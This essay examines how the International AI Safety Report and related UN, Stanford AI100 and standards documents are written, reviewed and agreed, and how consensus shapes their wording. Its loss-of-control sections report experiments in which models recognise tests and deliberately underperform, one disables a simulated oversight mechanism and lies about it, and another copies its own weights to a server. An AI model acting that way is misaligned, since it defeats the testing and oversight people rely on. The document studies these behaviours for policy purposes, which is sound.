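# Government and standards reports on AI safety, and how consensus review affects their reliability

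## What government and standards reports on AI safety are, and how they differ from academic papers

An assessment report judges the state of the existing evidence for people who have to make decisions, instead of presenting a new study. Governments, the United Nations and standards bodies now publish several kinds of document on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that do this or something close to it. The best known, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there on the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to identifying the AI risks that concerned them all. They also wanted a common account of the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report's second full edition, describe its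 mandate as producing an evidence base for critical decisions about general-purpose AI.

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term covers a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, but not a program that only looks for tumours in mammograms. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It is the first publication of a 40-member expert body (the UN Panel) that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The UN Panel writes that narrow systems bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution deploys them deliberately. General-purpose systems are more flexible and harder to govern in familiar ways.

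Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel uses the same term, though its summary discusses only the risk that it will be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. A good synthesis eases the dilemma a little because officials do not have to wait for evidence that has already been published, but it cannot supply findings that nobody has made yet. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

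A *multi-stakeholder* report involves several kinds of party, such as governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. For example, the reviewers of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report included 18 companies (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and about 30 civil society organisations.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formally define *consensus* in their Guide 2 of 2004. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition. It requires general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and a process in which the people in charge try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need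 not imply unanimity. A lone objector can therefore be overruled, and a document can count as a consensus document even if some of the people who worked on it think parts of it are wrong. The entry doesn't define "important" or "sustained", so someone has to decide whether an objector matters enough. Read literally, the definition also allows consensus when an objector gives up out of fatigue, because the opposition is no longer sustained.

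### Three kinds of vetting

Academic papers go through **peer review** at a journal or conference. A few specialists, usually anonymous and without ties to the authors, read one manuscript and advise an editor on whether the methods support the result. They may ask for changes, but the main outcome is acceptance or rejection. Nobody asks them whether the result is typical of the field. Much AI research reaches readers before peer review, as preprints or company documents. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules of procedure for the first edition of the international report, permits sources without peer review if they are of high quality, because the field moves so fast. The report's writers therefore do some of the checking that a journal would otherwise have done.

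In **expert review of a synthesis**, reviewers read a draft that summarises many other works and look for missing studies, unfair weighting, and sentences that go further than their sources. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, as well as to a group of senior researchers, the companies, and civil society groups. Bengio and colleagues took up the comments "where appropriate", so reviewers had no power to block the text. Some organisations were also involved in both the writing and the review. SaferAI, a non-profit, supplied a chapter lead and is listed as a civil society reviewer, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has a researcher in the writing group and is on the same list. Conflict-of-interest rules at a conference would normally prevent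 this. The overlap probably does little damage with this many readers, but "reviewed" has a looser meaning here than it does at a journal.

**Approval** means that representatives of governments or member organisations must vote for a text or agree to it before it is published. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for proposals for international AI assessments, governments agree each sentence of a summary. ISO's member bodies vote on draft standards. Approval tests whether the parties can accept the wording. This can improve accuracy, because a delegation with something to lose reads closely, but it can also keep out a true sentence that some delegation finds awkward.

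Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report and nominated its advisers, but they do not approve its text. Under the 2024 rules, the nominees advise, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, makes the final decision on wording. The UN Panel also had full discretion over the content of its preliminary report, and its members serve in a personal capacity.

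### The documents side by side

Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are state bodies that test advanced AI models themselves. Their reports are not assessment reports in the strict sense. Like academic papers, they contain new measurements, but the institutes publish them on their own authority, without going through a journal editor.

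Standards are even less like academic papers than government reports are. ISO (1976) defined a standard as a public document that all affected interests have helped to draw up and generally approve, based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", so practical know-how counts alongside experiments. A later ISO definition, quoted by the health-data standards group HL7 UK, gives the aim as the greatest possible order in a given context. This is different from establishing what is true. A standard for testing AI models could achieve its aim by getting everyone to test in the same way, even if a better way existed.

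Standards can also acquire legal weight. ISO/IEC's *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018), a draft circulated for comment and a vote, carries a warning on its cover that national regulations may come to refer to such texts. Members who vote against a draft can give their technical justification in a comment, according to WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a trade association's list of ISO terms.

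| | Academic paper | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel report | Government test report | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissions it** | Usually nobody; researchers pick a question and find funding | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | The government behind the testing institute | Members of the standards body; in Europe sometimes the European Commission |
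| **Who chooses the authors** | The researchers themselves | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's proposals | The institute | National bodies, which nominate experts to a committee |
| **What evidence it admits** | The authors' own data or argument, plus earlier work | High-quality sources, with or without peer review | The best evidence available at publication | The institute's own tests, often with access from the developer | Science, technology and practical experience |
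| **Who reviews it** | A few specialists, usually anonymous | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, companies, civil society | Panel members, who seek broad consensus | Mainly the institute; practice on outside readers varies | National member bodies, which comment on drafts |
| **Who has the last word** | The editor on publication, the authors on wording | The chair under the 2024 rules; in 2026 the writing team, led by the chair | The panel | The institute | Member bodies, by vote |
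| **What happens to dissent** | Co-authors can withdraw; critics publish replies | The 2024 rules offer advisory panel members a footnote or appendix | No member has to endorse every point | Usually no formal channel | Comments explain negative votes; the finished text has no minority opinion |
| **Whether it recommends policy** | If the authors wish | No | No; "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | Seldom | It sets out requirements or guidance, which laws can cite |

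The column for the International AI Safety Report combines two sources of authority because the 2024 rules cover only the first two publications, the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion over the content, and that the chair had ultimate responsibility.

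### One result, or the balance of a literature

Researchers who publish a paper are responsible for one result. For example, some researchers measure the length of the software tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves) can complete. They must defend their choice of tasks, their timing of the human programmers and their threshold for success. If the measurement is sound, they have done what they set out to do, even if it turns out not to represent what AI can do in other areas.

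When Bengio and colleagues listed such a figure among the year's key developments in February 2026, they took on a different obligation, because the figure then had to be a fair sign of where the whole field stood. They wrote that agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. To give a fair picture, they added that performance was "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some seemingly simple things. Another team could have cited the same studies accurately but put the failures first, leaving readers with a rather different impression. Peer review of the underlying papers doesn't prevent misleading emphasis of that kind. But a fair synthesis does protect readers from being misled by a well-executed study whose result happens to be an outlier, which peer review also lets through.

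The choice of topics also affects a report's balance. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and pointed to the UN Panel as a complement. Someone who read only the 2026 edition could easily assume those topics were left out because they matter less.

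An assessment must also be acceptable to the people who are meant to use it, which no paper has to be. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General presented the UN Panel as a way to help close the "AI knowledge gap". Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations report. Officials in these countries cannot check the findings themselves, but they can check who wrote the document, whether someone from their own country or region had a hearing, and whether the text favours a rival. Even an excellent synthesis would not serve the governments' purpose if half of them regarded it as American or Chinese advocacy.

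Review by people from 30 governments and 18 companies takes time, and AI continues to develop in the meantime. To reach wording that everybody can accept, the writers may make a weaker claim than the evidence supports. Individual responsibility for the text is also weaker. Researchers stand behind everything in a paper they publish, whereas the 2026 report, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The review procedures alone do not show whether the scrutiny makes the statements more accurate or only more cautious.

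### A panel without government nominees

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) also produces assessments, but governments do not nominate anyone to it. According to AI100's website, a standing committee of experts frames the questions and recruits a study panel of researchers every five years. Governments are not its client, though its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), was addressed to them as well as to the general public, industry and AI researchers. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) describes a panel of 12, led by Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, that includes the computer scientists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

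The AI100 panel criticized governments more bluntly in the body of its report than in its main findings. The main findings, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, describe AI governance as fragmented and say that states agree on little about its direction. In the body, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, a Russian newspaper article that draws on Japan's *Yomiuri*, the panel dismissed the declarations from international AI meetings as having no legal force or normative effect and criticized the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they have to win. The panel also called for people to treat the course of AI as a collective decision and not as fate, which Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes as the report's most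 political recommendation.

Bengio and colleagues could not have made that recommendation, since their report makes none on policy. They could have kept the criticism of the two powers, even though an advisory panel with a Chinese nominee would have reviewed it, because the nominees only advise. It is hard to know whether they would have thought it worth the dispute.

Independence from governments has weaknesses too. A small committee that picks a small panel can easily miss whole regions and disciplines. The organisers of the first AI100 report assembled its 17 members in a hurry, and later conceded that the group was less varied in geography and field than they had wanted. Nomination by 30 governments at least guarantees a spread of countries. Independence also didn't give the 2021 panel much foresight. According to *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Stanford HAI's announcement of a November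 2026 talk on the new report, Wooldridge planned to close by reviewing that panel's predictions and asking why the field's insiders underestimated how far developers would get by scaling up the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

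## How the International AI Safety Report is written and reviewed

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the International AI Safety Report and gave him a staff. On 1 February 2024, the British government published the report's "principles and procedures" in 33 short numbered paragraphs. Bengio and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed to them, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition.

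Britain told the participating countries that it would provide the secretariat, which organises the report, until they agreed on a long-term international home. They had not agreed on one by February 2026. Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat members at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal institute advised by Bengio, who chairs the report. The people who collect and sort the comments on a draft therefore work either for the government that commissioned the report or for an institute with ties to its chair. The Security Institute also tests AI models, and some of its results appear in the 2026 edition as evidence.

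### Who appoints whom

Under the UK government's rules, Bengio, as chair, has the final say on the report's wording, its scope and who belongs to the writing group. He also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers. Countries choose their own nominees to the panel, but Bengio chairs its meetings, and the rules call for at least two meetings per report. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises Bengio on whom to recruit and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience.

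This is a lot of power for one person, and Bengio has strong opinions about AI. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that some worries that were purely theoretical a year earlier now had evidence behind them, and that the next move was up to policymakers. He offered his hopes for an international agreement as a researcher, not as chair. The rules restrain him mainly through principles: the experts must represent a breadth of views, and the text must explain where and why they disagree and may not recommend policies. But only the chair decides whether a draft meets these principles.

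In practice he picked a mixed group for 2026. The 24 senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more sceptical of such scenarios. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a book with Narayanan about overblown claims about AI, is one of the 33 writers.

More than half of the nominees to the expert panel held posts in governments or international organisations, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025. The list has 31 names, with two countries still to nominate someone. Brazil, China and India nominated professors, Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States nominated a deputy general counsel from its Department of Commerce, though it has no nominee in the 2026 edition. The British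 nominee was the chief scientific adviser of the department that publishes the report.

Panel members also agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which is an odd duty for a reviewer. This duty gives them a reason to make sure the text is right, but also a reason to keep out anything that would embarrass their ministers.

### When panel members disagree

The rules deal with disputes in four steps:

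1. The chair and the secretariat work to reach consensus among the panel members on the content.
2. If the panel has met and still cannot reach consensus, the chair makes a final decision on the substance of the differing views.
3. The panel receives a near-final version of the report.
4. Members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member can ask for a footnote only after the chair has ruled, so a footnote cannot hold up publication. Writers, senior advisers and companies that object to a passage do not have this option. The rules do not specify how long a footnote may be, who words it or whether it names the member's country. They don't provide for a vote either, so readers may never learn whether one member or fifteen opposed a sentence.

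The UK government said these rules were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, and Bengio has said the same of the report itself. At both the IPCC and Bengio's panel, experts synthesise a literature and consult people from many countries. But unlike the IPCC, Bengio's panel does not negotiate each sentence of a summary, and under the rules a nominee who objects can at most add a note.

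Publishing the International AI Safety Report without government approval is faster, but no government has committed itself to anything in the text. A minister can ignore the report without contradicting the country's own delegates, which would be harder if those delegates had approved a summary line by line.

Some bargaining probably still goes on. The chair has to seek consensus first and would presumably rather avoid a footnote in which a large country disputes a main finding, so a nominee who hints at one might get a softer sentence instead. Countries also take part voluntarily, so a chair who constantly overruled the panel would risk losing members. It is hard to tell how strong these pressures are, because readers can't see which sentences were softened.

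The British government says on its page for the 2025 edition that industry and governments had no influence over the content, which is a stronger claim than the procedure supports. In the same passage, it says industry gave valuable input, which the writers included "where needed". If a company's comment led to a change, the company influenced the content in the ordinary sense of the word. The defensible claim is that neither companies nor governments could force a change.

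### Whether the rules still apply

The 2024 provisions on organisation and disputes cover only the first two publications, and the rules call for a review and an update before any further reports. Strictly speaking, the 2026 edition therefore needed new provisions on both.

It is not clear whether the 2026 edition got new rules. The old ones are on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose change log shows only one amendment up to 4 July 2025, a new list of panel members. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. The report has since moved to its own website, and revised rules may have appeared there, but the account of the process at the front of the 2026 edition mentions neither the old rules nor any new ones.

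Practice has changed in other ways besides the move to joint discretion over the content. The 2024 rules gave the United Nations a nominee but did not mention the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has one. The most important open question is whether panel members could still insist on a footnote in 2026. Bengio and colleagues write only that the panel gave technical feedback.

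### The review of the 2026 edition

Subject experts commented on early drafts of the 2026 edition. The panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then commented on a consolidated draft. The contributor lists show roughly how many people took part.

| Group | Number in 2026 | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 | 2 lead writers, 3 chapter leads, 4 core writers and 24 others |
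| Informal reviewers | 71 | Individuals, presumably including the experts who read early drafts |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Mostly professors, from computer science, economics and other fields |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 | Think tanks, academies, research institutes and associations |
| Industry reviewers | 18 | AI developers, and firms that use, test or advise on AI |

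The usual phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct, but only 29 of them are countries. This figure comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

The industry list includes Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make the kind of models the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues explain in their chapter on risk management that developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. Developers can therefore spot factual errors that academics would miss, but they can also press for gentler wording about their own products.

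The report gives 12 examples of language systems. Five come from companies on the reviewer list, and another five come from Chinese developers that did not review the draft (Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek). China did have a nominee on the panel, two senior advisers work at Tsinghua University, and one of the writers works at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. But none of these people could correct a statement about DeepSeek's internal testing the way OpenAI could correct one about its own.

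The rules require transparency about contributors' interests, which the 2026 edition provides unevenly. It lists an institution for each writer and senior adviser but names the 71 informal reviewers without their employers. At least two of these reviewers, James Manyika and Allan Dafoe, held senior posts at Google and Google DeepMind. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. Without these, outsiders cannot tell which changes a company or government obtained.

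In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that the British-led project had achieved a great deal quickly but had a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. The review lists have since grown long and include organisations from Kenya, Rwanda, India and Türkiye. The Carnegie Endowment is now on them too, with one staff member among the writers and another among the senior advisers. In all, five of the 30 civil society reviewers have somebody in the writing group.

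### What counts as a source

The 2024 rules require the writers to acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. The rules also require sources to be of high quality, whether or not they have been peer reviewed, but do not define high quality, so the writers have to judge each source themselves.

The International AI Safety Report often relies on sources that have not been peer reviewed. Of the first 154 entries in the 2026 report's reference list, only about 40 cite a journal, a conference volume or a book. Most of the others are preprints, company documents and think-tank reports. Some of the preprints later passed peer review, so the share of reviewed work is somewhat higher. Even so, citing only peer-reviewed work would have meant leaving out most of what is known about the newest models.

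In the report's reference list, Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark "industry-affiliated" references, which they define as papers published by a for-profit AI company or papers where more than half of the authors work for one. Of the first 154 entries, 58 (38%) have an asterisk. The share across the whole report is probably lower, because these entries come from the background chapter, which names dozens of products and cites their makers' own descriptions. In the section on loss of control, only 5 of the 64 newly cited works have an asterisk.

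The asterisk is also missing from a good deal of company research. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which a team almost entirely from Google introduced the transformer, has no asterisk. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback and the *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, don't have one either. All 58 marked entries are preprints or material that companies published themselves. The report team seems to have left company research unmarked once a journal or conference had accepted it, although the stated definition makes no such exception. The asterisk is a useful warning that a company is describing its own work without outside review, but its absence doesn't show that a source is independent.

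### One finding, from experiment to press release

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. These tests are much less useful if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues treat this as one of the main developments of 2025 and discuss it at every level of the report, from the detailed section on loss of control to the executive summary.

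The detailed section reproduces two extracts from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, both from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model, which is the text it generates before answering. In one test, the researchers asked o3 questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of those capabilities. The extract describes this as a possible test of alignment and discusses failing on purpose in order to be deployed. In the other test, they gave o3 a list of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. That extract describes the tasks as making no sense and possibly being a test.

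For the general claim, the section cites five works. Two are system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The other three have no asterisk. The wording then changes from place to place:

| Where | How the finding reads |
|---|---|
| Heading above the two extracts | Models can "sometimes" identify when they are being evaluated |
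| Main text of the section | Leading models are "starting to reliably demonstrate instances" of situational awareness |
| Box at the start of the section | Models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests" |
| Executive summary | It has become "more common" for models to distinguish tests from real-world deployment |
| Press release | "Some models" can distinguish the two and can alter their behaviour accordingly |

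"More common" describes a trend, which the section supports with examples and citations. The trend may well be real, but the section does not give the share of tests that models identified in 2024 and in 2025, so a policymaker who turns from the summary to the chapter won't find out how large it is.

A model can identify tests without being able to distinguish them from real use. If it voiced suspicion about every prompt, it would identify every test but also mistake ordinary conversations for tests. The extracts from o3 show suspicion during tests, but not how the model behaves outside them. Bengio and colleagues cite three other works for the ability to distinguish the two contexts, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but they don't explain in either the section or the summary that this is a stronger claim.

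The executive summary also leaves out the laboratory setting. According to the section, current systems don't consistently show such abilities in deployment, and when they show them in experiments, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught. The summary does say, one sentence earlier, that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. It also keeps the hedge in its warning about consequences, saying that dangerous capabilities "could" go undetected. Overall, the summary is more careful about how bad the problem might be than about how widespread it is.

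The press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), restores the limit to "some models" but adds that these can change their behaviour to suit the situation. Most of the section's evidence for this comes from several experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results show that the models responded to stated consequences, but not that they had worked out for themselves that they were being tested.

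The half-hour figure for software tasks that AI agents can reliably complete changed more in the press release, which says agents can complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Both figures can be true if the longer one allows for more failures, and the press release omits the word "reliably". The 2024 rules cover the wording of the report but not of press releases, although far more people will see the press release, or an article based on it, than read the section on loss of control.

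### The editions and the Key Updates

Under the 2024 rules, the first report was due in two stages, with an interim version in the second quarter of that year and a fuller one in the fourth. The fuller version was a few weeks late. Bengio's team had issued five publications by February 2026.

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | First stage of the full report |
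| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Nearly 300 pages, 96 experts |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and what they imply for risk | Short update |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management | Short update |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | 220 pages, over 100 experts |

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the 2025 edition, reports that edition's size, and Transformer reports the size of the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition is shorter partly because the team narrowed its scope.

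Full editions had trouble keeping up with new AI developments from the start. Knott notes in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, that the first full edition included a last-minute "Chair's update". OpenAI had presented a new model, o3, too late for the chapters to cover it, so a separate note under the chair's name described it. The chair had the final say over content, and so could add the note quickly without reopening the text to everyone.

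The Key Updates, short publications between full editions, were a more regular solution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and on the same day they wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves much too fast for one report a year. Their example was reasoning models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these were new and nobody knew quite what they would lead to, and nine months later millions of people used them every day.

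The team kept its reviewers and gained speed because a short text on one subject gives contributors less to read and argue about. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the Second Key Update, lists senior advisers and a secretariat from the same two institutes among its contributors. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names a panel member and four Australian organisations that contributed.

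Bengio and colleagues introduced the Key Updates to close a gap of nine months, but no third update seems to have followed the 2026 edition. The Australian government still counted two on a page last revised on 1 June 2026. The 2026 edition drew on evidence from before December 2025, so by December 2026 even its newest sources were a year old.

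## Where the International AI Safety Report's contributors disagreed, and what happened to the text

Only one member of the Expert Advisory Panel has recorded a disagreement in the interim report of May 2024 or the two full editions. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so twice near the end of the interim report, under the heading "Differing views". About 30 other nominees had the same option under the 2024 rules and did not use it.

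In the first entry, Seoighe objected that the interim report's language was too negative overall. The report states that the future of AI is not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its tone could leave the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, along with the regulation that could limit the harm, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

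Neither entry disputes a finding. Someone could accept every paragraph of the interim report and still agree with Seoighe's objection to the report as a whole. This may be why the objections ended up on a separate page. A chair can settle a disagreement about one sentence by changing it, but addressing a complaint about tone or coverage would have meant rewriting much of the document, and Bengio's team was short of time.

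Neither full edition has a page of differing views. This shows that nobody took a disagreement as far as a published note, but little else. The 2024 dispute rules still applied to the first edition, so members could presumably have asked for a note. That edition of the *International AI Safety Report* states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so the missing page can't mean that everyone agreed. The writers may have met the objections with edits, or members may have decided that a footnote wasn't worth the trouble. It is not clear that the option still existed for the 2026 edition.

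### Loss of control in three editions

The sections on loss of control are a good place to look for the effects of consensus-seeking, because all three documents have one and the experts disagree about this risk more than about most others.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What loss of control means** | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it | As in 2025, but regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
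| **Systems at the time** | No significant risk, by "broad agreement" among experts | Not capable of undermining human control; "experts agree" | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, below the level needed |
| **How likely experts think it is** | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
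| **Human extinction** | Appears only in a quotation from an open statement | Some experts "give credence" to it | Same wording as 2025 |
| **Need to prepare** | Unclear whether it would take many years | Could require "substantial advance preparation" | Same wording as 2025 |
| **Main evidence** | Mathematical models and a few case studies | Tests of new models, plus mathematical models | Laboratory experiments on current models |
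| **Works cited for the first time** | 33 | 58 | 64 |

The evidence improved between 2024 and January 2025. The 2024 report relied on mathematical results showing that idealised agents tend to resist interference because it obstructs their goals. It warned that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence a real system's goals. The January 2025 report also cited tests of OpenAI's o1 model. An outside organisation commissioned by OpenAI reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means achieving goals by evading human oversight.

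The 2026 section no longer uses the mathematical results and relies mostly on experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In another, a model copied to a new server what researchers had led it to believe were its own code and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour). These experiments are better evidence than theorems about hypothetical models because they test real ones, but they only show what models do in staged situations.

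The wording on severity became firmer between 2024 and 2025 and then stayed the same. For example, the interim report cited a statement in which several hundred AI researchers and developers called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but added that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* dropped this caveat and listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign. Both descriptions can be true, but the later one makes the statement look like stronger evidence of concern about loss of control. The 2026 section leaves the statement out.

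The wording on the likelihood of loss of control became vaguer. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, some experts thought it likely, some thought it implausible, and a middle group thought it improbable but serious enough to consider. The middle group's estimate changed from "low" to "modest" between those editions without explanation. The 2026 edition merged this group with the experts who think loss of control likely, and the text says the combined group finds the scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". That phrase would fit an estimate of 1% as well as one of 60%. The definition of loss of control also became stricter over time, so the estimates in the three editions don't refer to quite the same event.

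The 2026 edition does, however, present the sceptical view more fully. Bengio and colleagues give two of the sceptics' reasons: AI systems may never develop the necessary capabilities, and monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite four works for this side and six for the view that extinction is plausible. The corresponding sentence in the 2025 edition listed three positions without citations.

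The passages on jobs also lost information. The 2024 interim report described a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as a scenario that economists considered "relatively fringe". The 2025 report called the claim that AI might eventually drive down wages or employment "controversial". The 2026 report said that some economists predicted modest effects and others large ones. Opinion among economists may have shifted, since AI improved a lot in those two years, but the 2026 report doesn't indicate how many were on each side, so readers cannot tell whether economists were evenly split or one side was a small minority.

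Either consensus-seeking or ordinary editing could explain this. Almost any panel can accept "Some experts think X, others think Y", whereas a sentence on how many experts hold each view is likely to start a dispute over the count. But the 2026 edition is also shorter and has different lead writers, and outsiders cannot see the drafts to tell which explanation is right.

Companies are another possible source of pressure. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but 14 of them reviewed the first full edition. The passage on loss of control became more alarming between the two, so there is no sign that the companies watered it down. A passage that the companies disliked more would be a better test, though, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had themselves signed the statement on extinction.

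The 2026 report also replaced the earlier admission of disagreements "minor and major" with a description of a "high degree of convergence" on the core findings. Bengio and colleagues name three: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown, and risk management is improving but insufficient. None of these requires a view on how likely a catastrophe is, the question on which contributors had disagreed most.

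### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for restricting the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They think a careful synthesis is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited, because the evidence dilemma is worst there. They also wanted to complement other work, including that of the new UN Panel. They write that they decided after "extensive consultation" but don't say whom they consulted.

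The 2026 edition no longer has sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, market concentration or the global divide in AI research and development. Some of this material appears elsewhere in the report. For instance, the chapter on jobs includes figures on AI use, which is over half of the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but under 10% in many poorer countries. The edition also has a new section on human autonomy, which covers AI companions and the weakening of people's skills.

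The writers changed along with the subject. The 2025 group included Deborah Raji, known for her audits of facial recognition, Emma Strubell, who has studied the energy use of AI models, and Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI in Africa and other parts of the Global South. None of them is in the 2026 group, whose new members include two people from Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to very advanced AI, and one from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. A narrower report needs different specialists, so the change may have followed from the decision to narrow it, but it also left fewer writers who would have noticed what was missing.

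Two criticisms published before the narrowing are relevant to it. In 2024, Seoighe asked for more on society and fundamental rights. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the critical response to the 2025 edition, argued that even the broader version treated safety too much as a technical matter and paid too little attention to the organisations and people around a system. Roel Dobbe, who wrote it, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, so the team did at least hear from a critic.

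The main problem with the writers' reasoning is that uncertainty is an odd basis for choosing topics for policymakers. Evidence of bias is stronger than evidence on loss of control. The interim report had described well-documented cases in which AI systems discriminated by race, gender, age or disability and caused substantial harm. A minister could act on that evidence now, but a report that concentrates on the least certain risks is less help in doing so. The writers can fairly reply that many other bodies already cover discrimination and privacy, while few cover loss of control. That division of labour works if policymakers also read what the other bodies publish.

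Priorities also differ between countries. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and he called fair access to computing power and data essential. His tone is friendly and he doesn't object to the new scope, but the concerns he stresses are close to the subject of the section on the global divide, which the writers had just removed. In 2024, Bengio had singled out that divide as a topic he wanted the next report to discuss in more detail.

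### The United States withdraws its name

The first full edition lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce on the Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition lists the same countries except the United States. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one.

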